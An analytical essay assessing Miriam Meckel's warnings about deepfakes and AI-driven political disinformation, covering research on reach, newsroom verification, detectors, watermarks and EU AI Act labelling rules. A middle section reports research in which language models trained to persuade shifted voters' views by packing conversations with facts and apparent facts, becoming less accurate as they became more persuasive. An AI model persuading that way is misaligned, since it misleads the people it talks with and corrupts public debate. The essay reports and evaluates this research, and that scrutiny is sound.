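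Simon and Altay returned to the subject in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), after the many national elections of 2024, and still thought the fears overblown. It is hard for a political message to get noticed, and one that does must then compete with party loyalty, personal experience and everything else a voter has heard.

Andreas Jungherr, a political scientist at the University of Bamberg, had reached a similar view about an older fear, that algorithms choosing what people see would make real political exchange impossible. He writes in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Demokratie* (2023) that research had not confirmed this so far. He suspects that mixed media habits protect people, since someone with a heavily filtered feed may also watch the television news, which no algorithm has arranged for them. He and Ralph Schroeder had also argued in 2021 that the internet isn't flooded with fake news.

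Some writers also argue that alarm about disinformation itself does damage. Jungherr and Schroeder worry that governments could use measures against disinformation to police political debate. Lorenz Abu Ayyash, in his editorial for *Propaganda und Desinformation* (2025), an issue of the German politics and contemporary history journal APuZ, fears that people will suspect any controversial statement of being disinformation. The word would then lose its force, and truth and lies would become even harder to tell apart. Meckel wants to prevent that confusion, so the objection applies to careless versions of her own warning.

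The argument from limited reach is strong for ordinary fakes in countries with trusted news outlets, but weaker elsewhere. De Nadal and Jančárik object that researchers can't easily measure what circulates in encrypted messaging apps, and that a small group of believers can have a disproportionate influence on politics, as the American conspiracy movement QAnon did. Low average consumption in a few well-studied countries is also weak evidence about Slovakia, where trust in news is extremely low. And politicians who pass off a fake as genuine give it a reach that no anonymous account could match.

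### Slow damage, and persuasion without fakes

Another reply to the sceptics is that election results are the wrong outcome to watch. Godulla and Hoffmann worry about whole institutions, such as journalism and science, whose authority rests partly on the trust people have placed in photographs since 1839. They expect new ways of establishing what is true to take decades to develop, and the technology will advance faster. On this view, a deepfake could do harm without deciding any election, by making each later campaign a little harder to argue about. Pawelec makes a related point in the bpb paper, that fakes can deepen polarisation through confirmation bias even if nobody switches sides.

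Slow damage is hard to demonstrate. The loss of trust in the British experiment with the Obama video was so small that it would take nearly 70 such clips to lower a viewer's trust by one full point on the four-step scale, even if none of the effect faded. A heavy user of social media could probably see that many in a year. But the extra concern among the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*'s quiz-takers did fade, so the loss of trust might fade too.

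The more serious challenge to the sceptics comes from research without faked recordings. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, reports three experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Participants talked with one of 19 language models about political issues, 707 in all, and the researchers measured how much the participants' opinions changed.

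The conversations did shift people's views, and by more than a written message from the same kind of model. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added little, as Simon and his co-authors would have predicted. But additional training for persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. The most effective approach was to pack the conversation with facts and apparent facts. Hackenburg and colleagues checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made a model more persuasive also made it less accurate.

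That last result fits Meckel's *Spiegel* forecast better than any deepfake does. If an operator trains a chatbot only to persuade people, it will become less accurate, even if nobody tells it to lie.

ntv's *KI überzeugt bei Debatten mehr als echte Politiker* (2026) covers a study in which language models imitated politicians' statements and came across as more convincing than the originals. The researchers warned that this would make political debates easy to manipulate. By contrast, readers in the 2023 experiment trusted false news items by ChatGPT about as much as those by a person, although the two studies asked different questions.

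The sceptics can answer that volunteers in an experiment have agreed to talk politics with a machine, and few voters would do that with a party's chatbot. I think this is a good objection to fears about campaign bots, but a poor one to fears about general assistants.

People bring their own questions to AI tools, so nobody has to find an audience for them. Spielkamp (2026) argues in *KI und Demokratie*, published in the Berlin daily *taz*, that AI influences its users, and through them democracy, even when they use it for everyday purposes. Meckel made a related point to Fischer De Santi, that people hardly notice AI in the background. It is still unknown how much this everyday influence affects votes.

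### Checking pictures in the newsroom

Journalists have so far been more cautious about synthetic media than Meckel's fast market in spin would suggest. In 2023 Jungherr thought publishers might soon use AI to produce text, pictures and video automatically. Michael Davis and Monica Attard then interviewed editors and product leads across the Australian media. According to Godulla and Hoffmann's summary, these newsrooms mostly used AI internally, to transcribe, summarise and translate. They were very reluctant to show audiences synthetic voices or images because they feared losing credibility.

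That fear looks justified. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2025*, a survey in six countries, found that only 12 percent of people said they were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, compared with 62 percent for news made entirely by humans. Comfort isn't the same as trust, and people may not recognise AI-made news. But a publisher who wanted to replace reporters with AI would have to hide the change or persuade many unwilling readers.

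Nils Vief and colleagues interviewed 41 people who encounter disinformation in their work in German politics, administration, journalism and business. The journalists consistently checked suspicious material against other sources. Most of the others relied on intuition or had no systematic method.

The journalists' habit is better, because examining the fake more closely doesn't help people much. Mary Holmes and colleagues gave some of their 391 participants tips for spotting deepfake videos. The tips changed what people looked at, such as skin texture and facial movement, but detection rates remained modest. In a second study with 32 people, eye-tracking showed the same gaze patterns for real and fake videos. A reporter who phones the person in the video has a much better chance of identifying a fake, provided there is time before publication.

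This skill may even be worth money. *Transformation is a permanent state* (Utz), an interview with two leading editors of the German news agency dpa, presents verification as a competitive advantage in an age of AI fakes. The agency has an interest in saying so, but the finding that *Süddeutsche* readers cancelled less often after failing a picture quiz supports the claim. However, chatbots now answer questions about the news directly, and publishers lose visits that help pay for verification, so even an accurate newsroom can run out of money.

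The professionals Vief and colleagues interviewed worried most about fake images and largely overlooked fake audio, which circulated in Slovakia two days before the vote.

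## What does she propose, and would it work?

Meckel and Steinacker propose remedies on the last two pages of the 2021 paper. They say people should partly unlearn the habit of treating video as proof, every school should teach about deepfakes, and engineers should keep improving detectors and watermarks. They expect little from bans on the technology and prefer a mixture of legal rules and corporate self-regulation. Their model is a rule that chatbots must identify themselves. Meckel later added a rule about which decisions people may leave to AI.

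### Doubting the right clips

Meckel and Steinacker are right that people should only "partly" unlearn their trust in recordings. If people unlearned it completely, even a genuine recording of a minister taking a bribe would prove nothing, and the minister could dismiss it as fake (the "liar's dividend").

The useful amount of doubt depends on how common fakes are. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 percent of clips are fake, and that viewers doubt 60 percent of the fakes and 20 percent of the genuine clips. Out of 1,000 clips, they would doubt 60 fakes and 180 genuine ones, so three quarters of the clips they doubt would be genuine. This happens even though they judge most clips of both kinds correctly, because genuine clips outnumber fakes nine to one.

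Now imagine two school courses that both get pupils to doubt 80 percent of fakes. One makes them more suspicious of everything, while the other improves their judgement. These figures are invented too:

| Per 1,000 clips | Fakes doubted (of 100) | Genuine clips doubted (of 900) | Genuine share of doubted clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| No course | 60 | 180 | 75% |
| Course that spreads suspicion | 80 | 360 | 82% |
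| Course that improves judgement | 80 | 90 | 53% |

The suspicious pupils doubt 80 percent of fakes and 40 percent of genuine clips. That gap of 40 percentage points is the same as without a course, so they are no better at telling the two apart. Pupils from both courses would still get the same mark on an exam containing only fakes.

Meckel and Steinacker want pupils to know about deepfakes, question what they see and use software to verify videos. They don't explain how a teacher would stop the questioning from turning into general distrust, and recent experiments give only partial guidance. The *Süddeutsche Zeitung*'s picture quiz left readers a little more distrustful but also more loyal to the paper. But the quiz wasn't a course, and the researchers didn't test whether anyone became better at judging pictures. Mary Holmes and colleagues tested tips for spotting deepfakes, but participants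 were still only modestly good at it.

Schools would also need to know what to teach. Vief, Bösch and colleagues (2025) write in *Synthetic disinformation detection among German information elites* that the skills people need to recognise AI-made disinformation are still not clearly defined. They build on an earlier study of 2,501 people in Singapore, which suggested that people checking news first consult their own judgement, the source and the message itself, and look for confirmation elsewhere only if they remain unconvinced.

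A good fake passes the first step, so most viewers never reach the second. Teaching pupils to inspect skin and shadows improves only the first step, and the advice will become outdated as generators improve. It would probably be more useful to teach them when to go straight to the second step. When a clip would matter a great deal if true, pupils can ask who published it first and whether anyone independent confirms it. Unlike a list of typical flaws, that habit also helps them accept genuine clips.

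EU law has meanwhile become less demanding about AI education. The AI Act originally required companies that provide or use AI systems to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), companies need only take measures to support such knowledge, partly because the stricter duty burdened small firms. Both versions concern the kind of staff training that ada sells, so neither would require schools to teach about deepfakes.

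### Detectors and watermarks

Meckel and Steinacker suggest that technical methods "might be even more promising" than rules. Some detection programs search a video for joins between different sources or for added pixels. Another method, Eulerian Video Magnification, looks for a pulse. Each heartbeat slightly changes the colour of a face, and the software amplifies the change until it is visible. According to the paper, a deepfake would show no pulse.

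Pulse detection may catch some fakes, but a face swap starts from footage of a living actor, whose pulse could survive the editing. A forger could also train a generator to imitate one. The method can't detect audio-only fakes, such as the recording that circulated before the Slovak election.

Meckel and Steinacker concede that detection and forgery will advance together in an "arms race". A forger who has a new detector can train a generator against it, just as the discriminator trains the generator in a generative adversarial network. Meckel and Steinacker also fear a divide between people who can keep up with the technology and those "left to be deceived".

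The problem persists. In *Rechtliche und gesellschaftliche Herausforderungen und Potenziale von Deepfakes*, a report for the German parliament, Madeira and Albrecht (2025) warn that detectors can help improve deepfakes. They add that many detectors specialise in particular kinds of fake. A detector's high score on face swaps is therefore a poor guide to how it will handle cloned voices or video from future generators.

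The *Süddeutsche* quiz suggested that people are bad at recognising deepfakes unaided. Vief and colleagues report that most studies also find people rather poor at this, and they cite research showing that people overestimate their own ability.

Even software much more accurate than this could cause problems. Suppose a detector correctly judges 95 percent of fakes and 95 percent of genuine clips. If a platform runs it on every upload, and one clip in a hundred is fake, about 84 percent of the clips it flags will be genuine. If a newsroom runs it only on suspicious clips, half of them fake, 95 percent of the clips it flags will be fake. Detectors are therefore better suited to supporting an investigation than to removing fakes from a platform automatically.

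In principle, watermarks remove the need to guess. A program changes a picture by amounts too small to notice, and a matching program reads the hidden pattern. Meckel and Steinacker propose such signals as clues that a video is authentic, while EU law requires them in AI output. Under either approach, a missing watermark doesn't show whether a clip came from an AI generator whose owner switched off the marking or from a witness's phone.

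Madeira and Albrecht also discuss cryptographic signatures. A publisher signs a file with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and whether it has changed since. They warn that malicious actors can manipulate or bypass both methods. A valid signature can't prove that nobody staged the scene, but it ties the clip to someone with a reputation to lose. That is useful if people respond to fakes by relying more on trusted sources.

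### Deception as unfair competition

Meckel and Steinacker base their case for legal rules on an analogy with competition law, under which states step in when companies distort the market for goods. They ask whether disinformation distorts the market for opinions in the same way. A forger wins supporters without offering a better argument, much as a dishonest seller wins customers without offering a better product.

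They conclude from this that free speech doesn't necessarily protect every deepfake. If someone makes and uses a realistic recording to deceive people, for instance to further a political goal, the state could treat it as a distortion of competition. They first want a good deal of public debate about how far such rules should go.

In 1974, Ronald Coase described the usual view that governments should largely keep out of ideas. Meckel and Steinacker see good reasons for this view, since constitutions protect speech and the press. Coase himself thought the same standard should apply to goods and ideas. That could support more regulation of ideas, but it also raises an objection, because if officials are too incompetent or self-interested to regulate ideas, perhaps they should regulate goods less as well.

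The harder problem for the analogy is self-interest. A government that rules on political videos is judging material about itself and its rivals, whereas an inspector who weighs loaves of bread has no stake in the result.

The analogy therefore works best for narrow questions of fact. A court can examine whether a politician said certain words, but it has no comparable way to decide whether a campaign film gives a misleading impression of immigration. Rules would also have to cover how people use a recording. Jordan Peele's Obama video was honest as a whole, but the British experimenters made it deceptive by cutting the reveal.

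Such a rule would fill a gap in German law, which has no explicit rule on deepfakes. As Madeira and Albrecht explain, victims can rely on their rights to their own image and personality, on copyright and data protection, and on some criminal provisions. Most of these rights belong to identifiable people. Voters misled by a fake suffer a different harm, and an invented citizen on a party's Instagram account has no rights.

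A new rule wouldn't remove the practical obstacles, however. Many forgers work abroad, evidence is hard to obtain, and victims report that the authorities are often reluctant to prosecute. China's law on synthetic media shows the danger of going too far. It imposes a sweeping ban on misuse, requires real names and labelling, and makes no exceptions for opinion or art.

### The EU rule they overlooked

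Meckel and Steinacker complain that the word "deepfakes" does not appear in the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI law, but the proposal did cover them. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission*, Article 52 required disclosure when AI had generated or manipulated realistic images, sound or video. The proposal used the spelling "deep fake", so a search for the single word could have missed it. The proposal was also only weeks old when their paper went to press.

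The legal scholar Angelica Fernandez, by contrast, was surprised that the proposal covered deepfakes at all, given how hard they are to define, and had concerns about enforcing the disclosure duty.

Because of the mistake, Meckel and Steinacker also missed useful support for their proposal. The European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021) included transparency rules for AI systems that interact with people, so the Commission was already proposing something very close to the self-identifying chatbot they recommend.

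These duties are now in Article 50 of the AI Act. *Transparency Obligations for All AI Systems* (Barata Mir, 2025) sets out the rules for chatbots, machine-readable marks and deepfakes. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) also covers AI-generated text on matters of public interest. An amending law, the "Digital Omnibus", then delayed one of the duties for older systems (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

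| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Tell people when they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| Label deepfakes, and AI-made text on matters of public interest | 2 August 2026 |
| Put machine-readable marks in the output of new AI generators | 2 August 2026 |
| Put the same marks in the output of generators already on the market before that date | 2 December 2026 |

According to the Luxembourg industry federation FEDIL, companies that break these rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Material published before the rules applied can stay unlabelled.

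The EU has also adopted something like the mixture that Meckel and Steinacker wanted. Independent experts drew up a code of practice on how to comply with the labelling duties, according to Munch's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Companies can choose whether to follow the code, but the duties bind them either way. Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) predicts that the code will become an important reference point for proving compliance.

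Labels mainly help with people who obey the law. They would probably have made campaigns like Germany's more open, but whoever forged the Slovak recording would hardly have labelled it. People who get used to labels may even trust an unlabelled fake more.

The definition also has a gap. Article 50 covers deepfakes that resemble existing people, objects, places or events, and it isn't obvious that this includes a photorealistic image of a pensioner who never existed. The generator would still have to put a hidden mark in the picture, but a voter scrolling past wouldn't see it.

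People can be persuaded by a chatbot even when its identity is disclosed. In experiments by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, volunteers had agreed to talk politics with a machine, and it still changed their views. In the Migros interview with Fischer De Santi, Meckel calls language models "masters of rhetoric, but not guardians of the truth" and says that their apparent authority comes from us. A notice that the speaker is a machine may prevent impersonation, but users also need to know that a fluent answer can be wrong.

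### When a ban might work

A recent EU ban is now a test of Meckel and Steinacker's doubts about bans. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has prohibited AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. The first part targets "nudifier" apps. The ban covers systems built to make such images, and others that can foreseeably produce them if their providers have not taken reasonable precautions. Providers may still develop the underlying ability to generate or alter images.

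This is narrower than the ban on deepfake technology that the paper doubted, and it covers the kind of deepfake that made up most of the early material online. Legislators could draw a fairly clear line because the depicted person either consented or didn't. Political deception has no equivalent test, since satirists don't need a senator's consent and a candidate who consents to a flattering fake may still mislead voters. So even if this ban succeeds, it will be weak evidence that a ban on political deepfakes could work.

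### Keeping people in charge

Meckel told Fischer De Santi that her most important rule for a global AI law would be that AI must never decide what AI may decide about. She said many legal systems leave the final say to humans for good reasons. As a warning, she cited the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, which had ordered civil servants to justify their jobs by email. She said AI then helped evaluate who could stay, and she called this undignified.

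Taken literally, the rule would forbid ordinary uses of AI. An AI agent that assigns parts of a task to other agents is deciding what AI decides, and in the same interview Meckel expects people to work with teams of such agents. The rule makes more sense when applied to public power. For example, a parliament could let AI sort citizens' letters, but people would have to decide which letters it may set aside. The rule does little against deepfakes, because a person has usually decided to deceive.

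Meckel is a fellow at the Thomas Mann House in Los Angeles from September to December 2026. According to the house's profile of her, she wants to explore how AI can strengthen democracy and, with partners from technology and science, to create the basis for citizen dialogues that AI moderates and analyses. This project is more modest than the automated voting system in *AI Suffrage*, a 2022 paper she co-wrote, which surveyed people in four countries about their acceptance of such a system.

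According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, participants in such dialogues must have relevant information, be heard on roughly equal terms and aim at the common good. It must also be clear how the discussion led to the results. Small citizens' juries can hold high-quality discussions, but a few dozen people can't represent a whole country very well.

AI could plausibly help with this, since one system could moderate thousands of small groups at once. If organisers invite people by lot and check who they are, the dialogue would also be much harder to flood with fake comments than an online forum. The analysis is more difficult, because when AI condenses 10,000 conversations into two pages, participants need a way to trace what happened to their own arguments. Meckel's own rule would also require people to decide what the AI may leave out.

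Meckel gave her radio interview of 15 November, Deutschlandfunk's *KI als Chance für eine bessere und transparentere Demokratie* (2026), during the fellowship. The station introduces it by saying that AI can be very useful to democracies under the right conditions. Spielkamp, by contrast, calls AI and democracy a toxic relationship in his headline. Organisers of citizen dialogues could test Meckel's hope fairly directly by randomly assigning similar groups to human or AI moderators, then asking the participants whether the summary matched what they had said.
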